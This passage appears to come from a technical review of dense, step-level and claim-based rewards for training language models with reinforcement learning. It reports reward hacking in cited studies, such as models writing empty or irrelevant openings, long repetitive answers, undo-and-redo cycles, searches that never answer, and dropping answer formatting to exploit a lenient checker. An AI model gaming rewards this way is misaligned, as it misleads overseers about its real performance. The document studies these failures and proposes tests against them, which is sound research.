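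PURE still worked far better than summing. With process rewards alone, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 49.3%, about the same as with rewards for correct answers alone (48.3%). Training remained stable until step 270, when correctness fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The model had begun to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The process reward model reads from left to right, so its high scores for these openings didn't account for the fact that nothing followed. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that relied on process rewards alone. Adding answer rewards for a tenth of the problems prevented it in the main run.

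A run with doubled process rewards failed in another way, even though it also included some answer rewards. At step 361, some very long, repetitive responses reached the right answer, and the answer checker accepted them. Training collapsed within five updates. Using a detector to deny reward to such responses barely helped, because the model learned forms of repetition that the detector missed.

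### A baseline that charges for each step

Cheng and colleagues also produced a failure by changing only the baseline, the quantity subtracted to reduce noise. They took the average reward per step in the other responses to the same problem and subtracted it once for every remaining step. Suppose that average is 0.2 and two responses each have a total reward of 0.8. The first token of a one-step response gets a weight of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, while the first token of a four-step response gets 0.8 − 4 × 0.2 = 0. The update therefore favours the response with fewer steps even though the rewards are equal, and the model ended up writing its whole solution as one very long step.

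This baseline is invalid because it depends on how many steps the model writes later. Cheng and colleagues replaced it with an average over token positions up to the maximum length, which doesn't depend on the number of steps.

The same mistake is easy to make with claims, because subtracting the group's average verdict from each claim's verdict looks like ordinary normalisation. The total becomes the sum of the verdicts minus the average times the number of claims. This adds a penalty for each claim, and nobody chose its size, which changes as the model improves. If most claims are false, the average is negative and each additional claim earns a bonus.

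### Credit for progress only

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, work with models that act over several turns, for example to do household tasks in a text-based game. They break a task into conditions, such as finding an object, picking it up and putting it in the right place. They then score progress with a potential, which is roughly the share of conditions currently met, with less credit for those that depend on an uncorrected mistake. Each turn earns a reward equal to the change in potential.

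In an early experiment with a simpler potential, they tried paying for increases without charging for decreases. The number of rewarded events per episode doubled from 8.6 in the first half of training to 17.3 in the second, while success fell from 17% to 14%. A short calculation explains why. Let $\Delta_t$ be the change in potential at turn $t$. Any sequence of changes satisfies

$$\sum_t \max(\Delta_t,0)=\Phi_T-\Phi_0+\sum_t \max(-\Delta_t,0)$$

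The left side is the total reward under progress-only credit. The right side is the net progress plus all the progress the model undid along the way. Picking up an object, putting it down and picking it up again therefore gets twice as much reward as picking it up once. With signed rewards, the negative reward for putting it down cancels the extra gain.

The opposite scheme, which penalized decreases and did not reward increases, kept success near 3%. The highest possible total under that scheme is 0, which a model can get by never making progress that it could later lose. Signed rewards avoided both failures. The drop from 17% to 14% is small, and Chen, Zhang and colleagues treat the experiment as a diagnostic, but the doubling of rewarded events matches the formula's prediction.

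Limiting the size of rewards can break the cancellation too. In most of their runs, the team capped every change at 0.3 in either direction. In a chain of three conditions that are all met, breaking the first lowers the potential by 0.83, because the other two depend on it. Repairing the mistake raises it by 0.50, and meeting the condition again raises it by 0.33. Without the cap, these changes cancel. With it, they become −0.3, +0.3 and +0.3, so the cycle earns 0.3. The models didn't learn to exploit this. Across 57,600 training episodes, such cycles occurred in 1.2% to 1.5% of episodes with no upward trend, and on average the cap removed more reward than it added.

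Claim rewards would have the same weakness if the reward for correcting a mistake were larger than the penalty for making it. The model could then earn rewards by stating something false and withdrawing it.

Even with signed credit, the total reward includes the final potential unless something cancels it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues observed the consequence in a question-answering task with a search tool. Their model, trained with credit for finding the necessary facts but no specific reward for answering, reached 36.9% accuracy at its best checkpoint. From step 330 on, it ran three searches on every validation question, never answered, and scored 0%. It could keep most of the potential without answering. Adding a bonus for a supported answer and penalties for an unsupported or missing one raised accuracy to 41.6%, compared with 39.5% for the method without step credit.

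### Lengthening the part before a mistake

Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff*, change the update weights instead of the reward. A stronger model reads each wrong solution and finds its first mistake. The tokens before the mistake then get a better weight than the tokens from the mistake onwards. If $A_{\text{cor}}$ and $A_{\text{inc}}$ are GRPO's weights for correct and incorrect responses, the new weights are

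$$A=\begin{cases}A_{\text{cor}}-b & \text{in a correct response}\\ \lambda A_{\text{cor}}-b & \text{before the first mistake}\\ A_{\text{inc}}-b & \text{from the first mistake on}\end{cases}$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much credit the valid part gets, and $b$ makes the weights of all tokens in the group average zero.

A model could exploit this by stretching the valid part. Han and colleagues give two conditions that rule this out when $b$ is positive. A correct response must have a higher total weight than any incorrect one, which holds if $\lambda<L_{\text{cor}}/L_{\max}$, where $L_{\text{cor}}$ is the average length of correct responses and $L_{\max}$ the maximum length. And an additional valid token must not raise an incorrect response's total, which requires

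$$\lambda A_{\text{cor}}-b\le 0,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \lambda\le\frac{b}{A_{\text{cor}}}$$

In an example group of four responses, two are correct and have 1,200 tokens each, and two are incorrect and have 1,600 tokens each, with the first mistake halfway through. GRPO gives the correct responses a weight of +1 and the incorrect ones −1. With $\lambda=0$, the weights before centring sum to 2,400 − 1,600 = 800 over 5,600 tokens, so $b=0.143$. The maximum length is 4,096 tokens, as in the team's training runs.

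| $\lambda$ | $b$ | Effect of 100 more valid tokens | Incorrect response at maximum length, almost all valid | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.143 | −14 | −585 | 1,029 |
| 0.5 | 0.286 | +21 | 878 | 857 |
| 1 | 0.429 | +57 | 2,341 | 686 |

At $\lambda=0$, lengthening the valid part lowers the total. At $\lambda=0.5$, lengthening it raises the total, and a long enough failed response scores slightly higher than a correct one. At $\lambda=1$, the failed response scores much higher. Han and colleagues report a typical $b$ of only about 0.05, which leaves little room to raise $\lambda$ above zero, so they use $\lambda=0$.

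The results agree only in part. Responses averaged 1,279 tokens with GRPO, 1,506 with $\lambda=0$, 1,481 with $\lambda=0.5$ and 1,959 with $\lambda=1$. Accuracy fell from 65.7% at $\lambda=0$ to 64.0% at $\lambda=1$, compared with 61.7% for GRPO. Relative to $\lambda=0$, setting $\lambda=1$ lengthened responses but 0.5 did not, although 0.5 probably violated the second condition.

The conditions also compare total weights, while the update compares the choices available at one point in the text. Suppose the next real step has a 50% chance of being wrong. If the model attempts it now, that step's tokens get +1 or −1 before centring, which averages 0. If it first writes a harmless sentence and then attempts the step with the same chance of success, that sentence gets +1 or 0, which averages 0.5. The update therefore favours delay even at $\lambda=0$. Han and colleagues also find that their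 method favours longer responses more readily than GRPO does, and the average response lengths are consistent with this.

Han and colleagues also treat every response that reaches the length limit as wrong from its first token, because a model could otherwise avoid a penalty by reasoning correctly up to the limit and never finishing. Claim rewards need a similar rule for cut-off answers. Penalising everything after the first mistake suits claim rewards less well, because it would punish many true claims. For example, a false birthplace doesn't make the next sentence about a prize false.

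### Mistakes a scorer repeats

Several of these failures began with a scorer's mistake, but many scorers make mistakes without causing such failures. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) offer an explanation from an experiment small enough to calculate exactly. They trained a tiny model on 64 single-digit multiplication problems, using a verifier that accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer for each problem. They kept the error rate fixed and varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer.

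Before training, about 13% of the model's accepted answers were wrong. When each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, training reduced that share to 2.5%. When all 64 problems had the same accepted wrong answer, the share averaged 16% after training, and true accuracy was 84% instead of 97%. The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so training on problems where an answer is rejected lowers its probability on all of them, while training on problems where it is accepted raises it. A control model with separate parameters for each problem didn't show this pattern.

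The ten runs with a fully shared wrong answer varied widely, from 2% to 56%, the outcome depended on the learning rate, and the model was very small. Even so, two repairs to the verifier that removed the same number of errors led to true accuracies up to 38 points apart, which suggests that error rate alone is a poor guide to a checker's safety. A model can exploit a claim checker on nearly every prompt if the checker passes any sentence containing the right name, but not if it misreads a few scattered documents, even if the overall error rate is the same.

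### Three causes

Some exploits would earn more reward even from a scorer that made no mistakes, because the rewards add up to a higher total for the wrong kind of response. Others earn more only because the scorer makes mistakes. In a few cases, the total doesn't favour the behaviour, but the estimator (the rule that turns rewards into update weights) does. The table sorts the cases by main cause and gives the likely result of using a claim checker that makes no mistakes.

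| Behaviour | Recorded by | Main cause | With an error-free claim checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold score falls as training continues | Gao, Schulman and Hilton | Scorer | Disappears if the claim score is the whole goal |
| Longer answers of no better quality | *ODIN* | Scorer | A sum of true claims can still favour length |
| Endless short steps | Gao, Xu and colleagues | Total, made worse by the scorer | Returns as repeated or trivial facts |
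| Planning without solving | Cheng and colleagues | Total | Returns as background without an answer |
| One enormous step | Cheng and colleagues | Estimator | Returns if each claim is compared with the group's average verdict |
| Empty or irrelevant answers | Cheng and colleagues | Scorer | Depends on the score for making no claims |
| Doing and undoing | Chen, Zhang and colleagues | Total | Returns if corrections pay and mistakes cost nothing |
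| Searching without answering | Chen, Zhang and colleagues | Total | Returns if credit for facts stays in the total |
| Longer valid beginnings | Han and colleagues | Estimator | Returns if safe claims put off the penalty for risky ones |

A better checker alone would fix few of these failures. If a failure comes from the total reward and claim checks are only an aid, the designer can remove the incentive by making the added rewards sum to the same amount for every response. If the claim score is the goal, the totals have to differ, so the designer has to change what the score counts. Neither change corrects an estimator that attributes a loss to the wrong token.

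One cause of reward hacking can also hide another. Summing the step scores ruined training at step 25, long before the process reward model's failure to detect empty answers could affect it. Using the minimum step score instead fixed the first problem, and the second appeared at step 270.

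## Whether dense rewards train better models than one score per response

A designer worried about these failures can give each response a single score instead. It is hard to tell from the literature what would be lost, because "dense reward" has several meanings. Some methods spread one score over many tokens without changing the total. Others give partial credit to responses that would otherwise earn nothing, which changes the total. In factuality training, people sometimes call a reward dense because it is a percentage instead of a yes or no, even though each response still gets one number.

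### Spreading one score over many tokens

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) ran an early and unusually clean test in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. They trained GPT-2 large to continue web text without insults or threats, using an automatic detector, Perspective, to score toxicity from 0 to 1. One version of the reward was 1 minus the toxicity of the finished text. The other rewarded each sentence with the toxicity of the text before it was added minus the toxicity after, so a sentence that raised the score from 0.1 to 0.4 received a reward of −0.3. These sentence rewards add up to the toxicity of an empty text minus that of the finished text, so the two versions differ only by a constant and have the same best policy.

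The test measured the most toxic of four continuations of each prompt. Average toxicity fell from 0.192 before training to 0.130 with one score per response and 0.081 with sentence rewards. Sentence rewards also kept the text more fluent. Perplexity, which is lower when a language model predicts the text better, was 9.58 before training, 11.75 with one score and 9.77 with sentence rewards. These are averages over three runs, but the continuations had at most 48 tokens, far fewer than a typical long answer. Sentence rewards also required one call to the detector per sentence instead of one per response.

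A second experiment by Wu and colleagues, on long answers, gives weaker evidence about the effect of reward placement. They trained separate reward models for relevance, factual errors and completeness on errors that people had marked in the text. A policy trained with these reward models did better on all three than one trained on people's choices between whole answers. But the two policies learned from different kinds of feedback, and their total rewards also differed.

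A reward model that judges whole responses can also supply per-token rewards. *RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the reward model to score the text after every token and rewards each token by the change in score. These rewards add up to the score of the full response minus the score of the prompt alone, so the best policy stays the same, with or without a KL penalty. Each reward depends only on the text written so far, and one pass through the reward model yields all the scores.

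The table compares RED with ordinary PPO. The margin is the percentage of cases in which GPT-4 preferred the trained model's response minus the percentage in which it preferred the starting model's.

| Task and model | Reward score, PPO | Reward score, RED | GPT-4 margin, PPO | GPT-4 margin, RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, LLaMA-7B | 1.46 | 3.48 | 2.0 | 39.0 |
| Questions, LLaMA3-8B | 3.97 | 5.63 | 12.5 | 13.0 |
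| Questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 4.16 | 4.50 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| Summaries, LLaMA-7B | 0.22 | 0.22 | 15.0 | 33.0 |
| Summaries, LLaMA3-8B | 1.88 | 1.99 | 59.5 | 57.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.62 | 1.67 | 31.0 | 44.0 |

The reward score rose in every row, as one would expect from faster learning on an unchanged objective, though in the fourth it rose only from 0.218 to 0.222. Learning a score faster helps only as far as the score reflects quality, and GPT-4's margin grew clearly in three rows but hardly moved in the others.

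Li, Li and colleagues also added random noise to the token rewards and subtracted the sum of that noise at the last token, so each response's total reward stayed the same. RED still beat the single score when the noise was as large as the normal variation between token rewards. Random noise averages out over many responses, but errors that consistently put reward on the wrong tokens may not.

Attention Based Credit (ABC) may make such a mistake. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide the final score among tokens according to attention weights, which measure how much the reward model's last layer draws on each token. They report faster and more stable training. But Li, Li and colleagues found that PPO with ABC reached a lower reward score than plain PPO in all four of their comparisons. They suspect that attention weights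 don't capture how much a token contributed. *SCAR* (2025) makes a similar objection and uses Shapley values instead. This method from game theory credits each piece of text with its average contribution when added to different combinations of the other pieces.

ABC also has the timing problem described earlier, since a token's share of the reward depends on the finished response. Suppose a response can end in two ways. The better ending brings the total score to 1.0 and its last token gets 10% of the attention, so that token receives a reward of 0.10. The worse ending brings the total to 0.5, but its last token gets 40% of the attention and receives 0.20. An algorithm that uses the reward-to-go favours the worse ending, because the lower total reduces the rewards of earlier tokens, which the reward-to-go at the last token doesn't include.

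Dense rewards can also change a response's total reward. In its first form, ABC adds the token shares to the original score, so every response receives twice its score. Without a KL penalty, this is safe because doubling every reward keeps the ranking. With a penalty, it has the same effect as halving the penalty's strength. Chan and colleagues argue that the method is safe because it is potential-based shaping, but their potential ends at the response's own score, which violates the end condition for such shaping. They also offer a weighted mix of the shares and the final score, which keeps the total equal to the original score.

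### Rewarding progress toward a correct answer

Where a program can check the final answer, a step's reward can be the change it makes to the chance of success. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, measure that chance under a separate model, which they call the prover. Let $V^\mu(s)$ be the probability that a prover $\mu$ reaches the right answer from the text $s$. For a response with $n$ steps, the rewards come to

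$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big(V^\mu(s_t)-V^\mu(s_{t-1})\big)=R-V^\mu(s_0)$$

where $R$ is 1 if the finished answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The total is the original reward minus a constant for the prompt, whichever prover one uses. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove a general version of this result. The amount by which an action improves on a policy's usual prospects, that policy's advantage function, can serve as a step reward without changing which policy is best. When the advantage is only an estimate, the possible loss grows with the error and with the number of steps.

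They also show that rewarding the chance of success instead of the change in it can lead to the wrong policy. In text, for example, a solution that reaches the right answer in two steps, with chances of 0.9 and 1, gets a total reward of 1.9, while a solution with ten idle remarks that leave its chance at 0.9 gets 9. Summing a process reward model's scores created the same incentive in the runs that ended in one-word steps and emojis.

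The effect of progress rewards also depends on how training uses them. If each step is weighted by the full reward-to-go, the progress rewards act only as a baseline, like any valid shaping, and the choice of prover doesn't affect the average update. If each step is weighted by its own progress alone, the average update is still correct when the model is its own prover, but a different prover biases it towards steps from which that prover would succeed, even if the model would not. This bias can help a model that almost never succeeds by itself, which fits the finding of Setlur and colleagues that suitable provers improve exploration.

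Searching through possible solutions was more than 8% more accurate when guided by the progress scores than when guided by a model that judges only final answers, and it used computing power 1.5 to 5 times as efficiently. The progress scores can therefore pick out good partial solutions, but this comparison doesn't measure how well a model trained on them would do.

### When no sampled answer is right

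Dense rewards seem to help most on problems the model rarely solves. If all eight sampled answers fail, a yes-or-no reward gives GRPO nothing to learn from. Clay and colleagues tested this with one competition mathematics problem that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 3.9% of the time. Training with a reward for the correct answer raised this to 10.2%. Adding partial credit from a language-model judge for reaching any of five intermediate results raised it to 92.2%.

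That effect is large, but they designed the reward for a single problem whose solution they knew. The partial credit also changed the total reward, since a failed attempt with three intermediate results earns more than one with none. This was necessary because adding the same total to every attempt would have left all failed attempts tied. Without a KL penalty, the best policy still produces correct solutions as long as every correct solution earns more than any incorrect one.

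In another experiment, Clay and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to write an exact film quotation, which it initially produced about 0.5% of the time. Rewarding only exact matches raised this to 10%, while rewarding closeness to the quotation raised it to almost 50%. For a version that started at 14%, rewarding exact matches worked better, raising the rate to 98.7%. Clay and colleagues think the closeness score gave the model too little reward for getting the last details right. Partial credit therefore seems most useful while success is rare. For claim checks, this suggests using verdicts on intermediate facts as rewards for hard questions, then phasing out those rewards once the model answers some of the questions correctly.

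### A theorem about final scores

Many researchers expected training from final scores to need far more data than training from step-by-step scores. Jia and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, it doesn't. They take a fixed set of recorded attempts, each with only its total reward, and fit step rewards whose sums match the totals as closely as possible. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the fitted rewards then predict the true expected reward $J(\pi)$ of any policy $\pi$ to within an error of order

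$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ is the number of attempts, and $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one. The coverage number $C(\pi)$ is the largest ratio, over all actions and situations, of how often $\pi$ takes an action in a situation to how often the policy that produced the data did. The guarantee for training on true step rewards depends on the same number, so the two guarantees differ by at most a power of $H$.

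The result is surprising because large errors in different steps could cancel in the total. The proof works because many routes pass through the same situation. If the fitted rewards were badly wrong before or after such a situation, the totals for some routes through it would also be wrong.

Because different texts never lead to the same situation, coverage of single actions amounts to coverage of whole responses, as Jia and colleagues note in discussing a related training method. The coverage ratio can become enormous. If a new policy doubles the probability of each of 20 tokens in some response, the ratio for that response is $2^{20}$, or about a million, and the number of scored responses required by the bound is about a million times what it would be with a ratio of 1. The theorem still gives similar guarantees for final scores and step scores, but with ratios this large both guarantees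 are weak.

The theorem also concerns previously collected data. PPO and GRPO sample new responses from the current model, which reduces the coverage problem, and the theorem doesn't address how noisy their updates are. Jia and colleagues suggest that any advantage of step scores in practice probably comes from the limits of current algorithms. If so, step scores could still help anyone using those algorithms.

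### One yes or no for the whole response

The simplest alternative to claim rewards is to score the response as a whole. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, give a response 1 if a checking model finds no contradiction between it and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. They call this Binary RAR (retrieval-augmented reward). Using GRPO for both, they compared it with VeriScore, the share of claims that the evidence supports. In the table, the first two measures for each model are percentages of wrong claims or answers. AlpacaEval measures how often a language-model judge prefers the model's answers to those of a reference model.

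| Model and measure | Untrained | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, long answers (% wrong) | 61.9 | 40.6 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, short answers (% wrong) | 60.6 | 42.3 | 27.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, AlpacaEval (% preferred) | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, long answers (% wrong) | 66.2 | 46.9 | 37.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, short answers (% wrong) | 68.7 | 62.2 | 41.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, AlpacaEval (% preferred) | 41.7 | 38.4 | 43.0 |

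Binary RAR reduced the 8B model's claims per biography from 30.0 to 13.6, while correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. About 1% of the lost claims were correct, compared with 18% for the biographies examined earlier.

An all-or-nothing reward favours making few claims or none, but the KL penalty can keep the model from doing so. At a penalty strength of 0.001, the best policy multiplies the probability of a passing response relative to a failing one by $e^{1000}$. The model therefore almost always writes a response that passes. Among passing responses, it keeps the proportions of the reference model, so a short safe answer gains nothing over a long correct one. If the reward is a percentage instead, a response that scores 0.92 gains a factor of $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million, over one that scores 0.90. The model is then still pushed to add easy facts or drop doubtful ones when its responses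 are already good.

Real training doesn't reach the best policy, and the yes-or-no reward can be exploited. In one set of runs, Chen, Asai and colleagues found that a penalty strength of 0.001 led to very short, uninformative responses, while 0.003 prevented them. The best policy is practically the same at both strengths, so the difference must come from how training proceeds. They also stopped training if a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any test of general ability, which would have helped preserve those abilities.

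The comparison also changes several things at once. Binary RAR judges the whole response and penalises contradictions, whereas VeriScore judges separate claims and penalises any that the evidence fails to support. Training with a yes-or-no version of VeriScore, with a pass mark of 0.5, still produced answers that did worse on AlpacaEval, and so did training with a 0-to-10 rating from the checker behind Binary RAR, so the yes-or-no format alone doesn't explain the result. For short questions, the result is probably due partly to Binary RAR giving "I don't know" the full reward of 1. After training, the 8B model declined to answer 55% of one set of questions.

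*Only Say What You Know* found almost no difference between the two rewards. It used both as rivals to its own method and tested them on five sets of long-form prompts, with a measure that combines the share of supported claims with their number. The averages were:

| Model | Untrained | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
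| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

Binary RAR scored higher than the VeriScore reward on two models and lower on two, never by more than 0.7 points. The measure is a form of VeriScore, which should favour the VeriScore reward. It also gives credit for the number of supported claims, which would partly hide a gain from more selective answers, and it can't detect irrelevant facts, the main damage Chen, Asai and colleagues saw from VeriScore. The two papers may both be right. Neither shows whether placing rewards within the response helps, because both rewards give the whole response one number.

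### The same budget for both sides

Comparisons of dense and sparse rewards usually give both sides the same number of training updates. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, also gave both the same number of generated tokens and the same training time. Their 1,668 runs on six models also covered ways of choosing training problems. The equal-budget comparisons of dense rewards used four of those models, all from the Qwen family. They wrote down their hypotheses and main comparisons in advance. The models solved mathematics problems with numeric answers, and the study measured the percentage of sampled solutions that were correct.

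Their main dense reward estimates progress by sampling completions. They cut each solution at five points and have the model finish it four times from each cut. The fraction of correct finishes estimates the chance of success from that point. For each of the six segments, they add the change in that chance to the response's ordinary GRPO weight. Because the model acts as its own prover, the added term points, on average, towards higher accuracy on that problem. This reward therefore avoids the faults in total reward and timing that affected many of the earlier examples.

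However, the dense reward requires generating many extra tokens. Each update uses 64 solutions and needs 64 × 5 × 4 = 1,280 continuations, which the system scores and then discards. These continuations account for 91% of all generated tokens. With a limit of 12.25 million tokens, plain GRPO made 584 updates to Qwen2.5-1.5B, while training with the dense reward made only 50.

After the same number of updates, the dense reward led plain GRPO by 1.5 percentage points, but it trailed by 14.3 points at equal tokens and by 7.8 at equal training time. By these figures, an update with the dense reward used nearly twelve times as many tokens as a plain one and took almost four times as long. The gap is smaller at equal training time because computers can generate continuations in large batches and the model doesn't train on them.

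Singh and colleagues then tried versions that need less compute, using new random seeds. A critic is a small model that predicts the chance of success from the policy's internal state, without generating any continuations. The table shows the difference from plain GRPO in percentage points.

| Source of step credit | Equal tokens | Equal training time |
|---|---|---|
| Four continuations per cut | −14.9 | −7.8 |
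| Two continuations per cut | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| One continuation per cut | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| Critic, credit for progress | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Critic, used as a baseline | +0.7 | −0.7 |

Using fewer continuations added little noise to the updates, because randomness in the continuations contributed only about 4% of the updates' average squared size. Most of the deficit came from the compute required. The baseline critic's lead of 0.7 points appeared only at the final evaluation and disappeared when the comparison included the time spent fitting the critic.

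Many solutions in these runs hit the 380-token limit, including 73% of those sampled before training, so the model was partly learning to finish in time. A further study raised the limit to 768 tokens and trained each of four dense methods for as long as plain GRPO, but none beat it. Using four continuations per cut trailed GRPO by 3.3 points. Using one trailed by 1.1 points, a difference uncertain enough that the two may be tied. A version of VinePPO, an earlier method, was also 1.1 points behind. Training on the continuations instead of discarding them did worst, finishing 5.2 points behind.

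The published VinePPO, by contrast, reached PPO's best accuracy in as little as a third of the time. It uses nine continuations at every reasoning step and a different training recipe. Singh and colleagues say they adapted the method without reproducing it, so their results don't rule out a better design.

### Good direction, bad result

In a separate study with a higher learning rate, Singh and colleagues removed the part of the dense reward's update that reweighting whole responses could have produced. They compared the direction of the rest with an independent estimate of the direction that most increases accuracy. The cosine between the two was 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement. Shuffling the credits among the segments of each response reduced the cosine to about zero, so the agreement depended on which segments received which credits.

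Even so, after equal numbers of updates, adding the dense reward with a small weight changed accuracy by at most three points in either direction. Multiplying that weight by five lowered accuracy by 12.4 points relative to plain GRPO. During those runs, the model's accuracy fell from 25% to 12%, although the updates stayed almost perfectly aligned with the estimated best direction. The model's choices became more random, and its KL divergence from its starting point was about 30 times as large as with the small weight. Singh and colleagues think the model over-optimised the reward.

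The way they scaled the credits may have contributed. They subtracted the average credit within each solution and divided by the largest. With four continuations, estimated chances move in steps of 0.25. If the only change in a solution is a random fluctuation of 0.25, the scaling can make its credit as large as the credit for a mistake that ruins a solution, and the weight of five then magnifies both. This is a guess, and the same scaling did no measurable harm at the ordinary weight in their equal-token runs.

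The sparse reward also had a weakness, because the usual answer checker accepted the last number in the text when the model hadn't put its final answer in a box. In some runs, with and without dense rewards, models gradually stopped boxing their answers. In one study, accuracy measured with this lenient checker was more than 10 points higher than with a strict checker, which accepts only boxed answers, in up to 49 of 408 evaluations. Training with the strict checker removed the drift in all 2,196 later evaluations without lowering accuracy.

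The computing power used for dense rewards could also have gone to selecting training problems. With the same number of tokens, training on problems with a predicted success rate near one half raised accuracy by 1.7 points for Qwen3-0.6B and 0.8 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B. This gain nearly vanished when plain GRPO started with twice the learning rate. An advantage of a point or two for a dense reward may therefore only reflect a poorly tuned baseline.

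### The price of a claim check

Little of this deficit applies directly to claim checks, because a checker reads the finished response and doesn't need continuations from the policy. But it does have to find evidence and run another model, often a larger one. Chen, Asai and colleagues used four copies of a 32-billion-parameter checker to train models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, and they had to collect web pages for every prompt in advance.

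No published experiment seems to compare claim rewards with a single score at equal training time, so their efficiency can't be fully compared. Chen, Asai and colleagues report that checking a whole response in one pass gave 2 to 4 times the throughput of VeriScore's claim-by-claim checks, depending on the response's length. They don't report how much of a training step the checks took. The table shows how much longer a training step would take with claim-by-claim checks than with a single pass, assuming that the speed-up applies only to the checking and that nothing else runs at the same time.

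| Share of the step spent on claim-by-claim checks | If one pass is 2 times as fast | If one pass is 4 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 times as long | 1.08 times as long |
| 50% | 1.33 times as long | 1.60 times as long |
| 90% | 1.82 times as long | 3.08 times as long |

To justify its extra compute, a claim-by-claim reward would have to improve the model correspondingly more per update. That seems easy if the claim checks take 10% of the compute, but at 90% the extra compute approaches that of the continuations used in mathematics.

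Assigning rewards to specific words adds little computation. A score such as the share of true claims already needs a verdict on every claim, so the only extra work is finding the words each verdict belongs to. For BALTO this took about 1% of a training step, so placement is worthwhile if it improves each update by more than about 1%. The evidence suggests that it can, but isn't decisive. BALTO made fewer errors than GRPO with one score from the same kind of check, but it also changed the balance between rewards and penalties. CorVer scored about two points higher with its signal on individual sentences than with the signal averaged over the response. RLFH's comparison didn't establish that total reward was equal under the two methods, and in mathematics PURE's step rewards alone did about as well as rewards for correct answers alone.

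## Testing a claim-based reward before and during training

Many of the faults described so far are visible in the sum of a response's token rewards. A designer can therefore look for them before training by making an edit of known value to a response and checking whether the total reward changes by the right amount.

### Scoring edited responses

Researchers already test other automatic scores this way. *reWordBench* (2025) rewrites prompts and responses without changing their meaning, which should leave a reward model's score about the same. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) appends phrases with no factual content to summaries, including a sentence asserting that the summary agrees with its source, and measures how much the scores change. Jiang and colleagues also added errors, giving each supported claim in a biography a 50% chance of becoming false before appending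 trivial or repetitive sentences. With enough of these sentences, the corrupted biographies had higher FActScores than the originals, but this never happened when the researchers used their claim filter, Core.

For a claim-based reward, the test could run as follows:

1. Write the objective as a formula, including the value of a refusal, before looking at any token rewards.
2. Collect a few dozen responses from the model to be trained. Include long and short ones, some with mostly false claims, and some that hit the length limit.
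3. Make one edit at a time: add a trivial true claim, repeat a claim, split one in two, reword one at greater length, delete a false one, delete a true one, and replace everything with a refusal. Work out by hand how much each edit should change the objective.
4. Add up the token rewards before and after each edit, first with verdicts entered by hand and then with the real extractor and checker. A mismatch in the first pass means that the reward formula is wrong. A mismatch only in the second comes from extraction, matching or checking.
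5. Confirm that tokens before the edit kept their rewards.
6. Score the unedited responses several times to see how much the total varies by chance.

Suppose someone asks which Nobel Prizes the Curie family won, and the model answers: "Marie Curie shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics. Her husband Pierre also shared in the same prize. She alone won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Their daughter Irène won the 1935 prize in Physics." The last sentence is false, because Irène's prize was in chemistry. We can treat each sentence as one claim. If each word and full stop is one token, every claim has ten tokens.

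The objective here is 1 for each distinct, useful true fact and −1.5 for each false claim, so this answer is worth 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. A per-token design gives 0.1 to every token of a true claim and −0.15 to every token of a false one. A per-claim design puts +1 or −1.5 on the claim's last token and ignores repeats. Both designs give the original answer 1.5 in total, so the changes are directly comparable.

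| Edit | Objective | Per-token design | Per-claim design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add "Marie Curie was a person." | 0 | +0.6 | +1 |
| Repeat the first sentence | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Split the first sentence: "Marie Curie shared a Nobel Prize in 1903. It was in Physics." | 0 | +0.4 | +1 |
| Reword the third: "In the year 1911 the winner of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry was Marie Curie and no one else." | 0 | +1 | 0 |
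| Delete the false sentence | +1.5 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Delete the third sentence | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Replace everything with "I don't know." | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

The per-token design fails four edits and the per-claim design fails two. Both pass the last three, so a designer who tried only deletions and refusals would have found nothing wrong with either.

Core's weights might fix the two remaining failures. Core weights a claim by $-\log P$, where $P$ is the claim's probability given only generic facts about the subject. A trivial claim has $P$ near 1 and so a weight near 0. Splitting a claim need not change the total weight. Suppose the probability that someone shared a 1903 prize is 1/100, and the probability that the prize was in physics, given that they shared it, is 1/5. The whole claim then has a probability of 1/500, and $\log 500=\log 100+\log 5$. A program that weights each claim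 separately would miss the condition in the second probability. Jiang and colleagues did not test these weights as training rewards.

Step 5 detects rewards with the wrong timing, even when the total reward is correct. A reward of $1/N$ for each true claim, where $N$ is the number of claims, fails this step. The per-token design also fails because changing "Chemistry" to "Physics" at the end of the third sentence changes the reward on the words before it.

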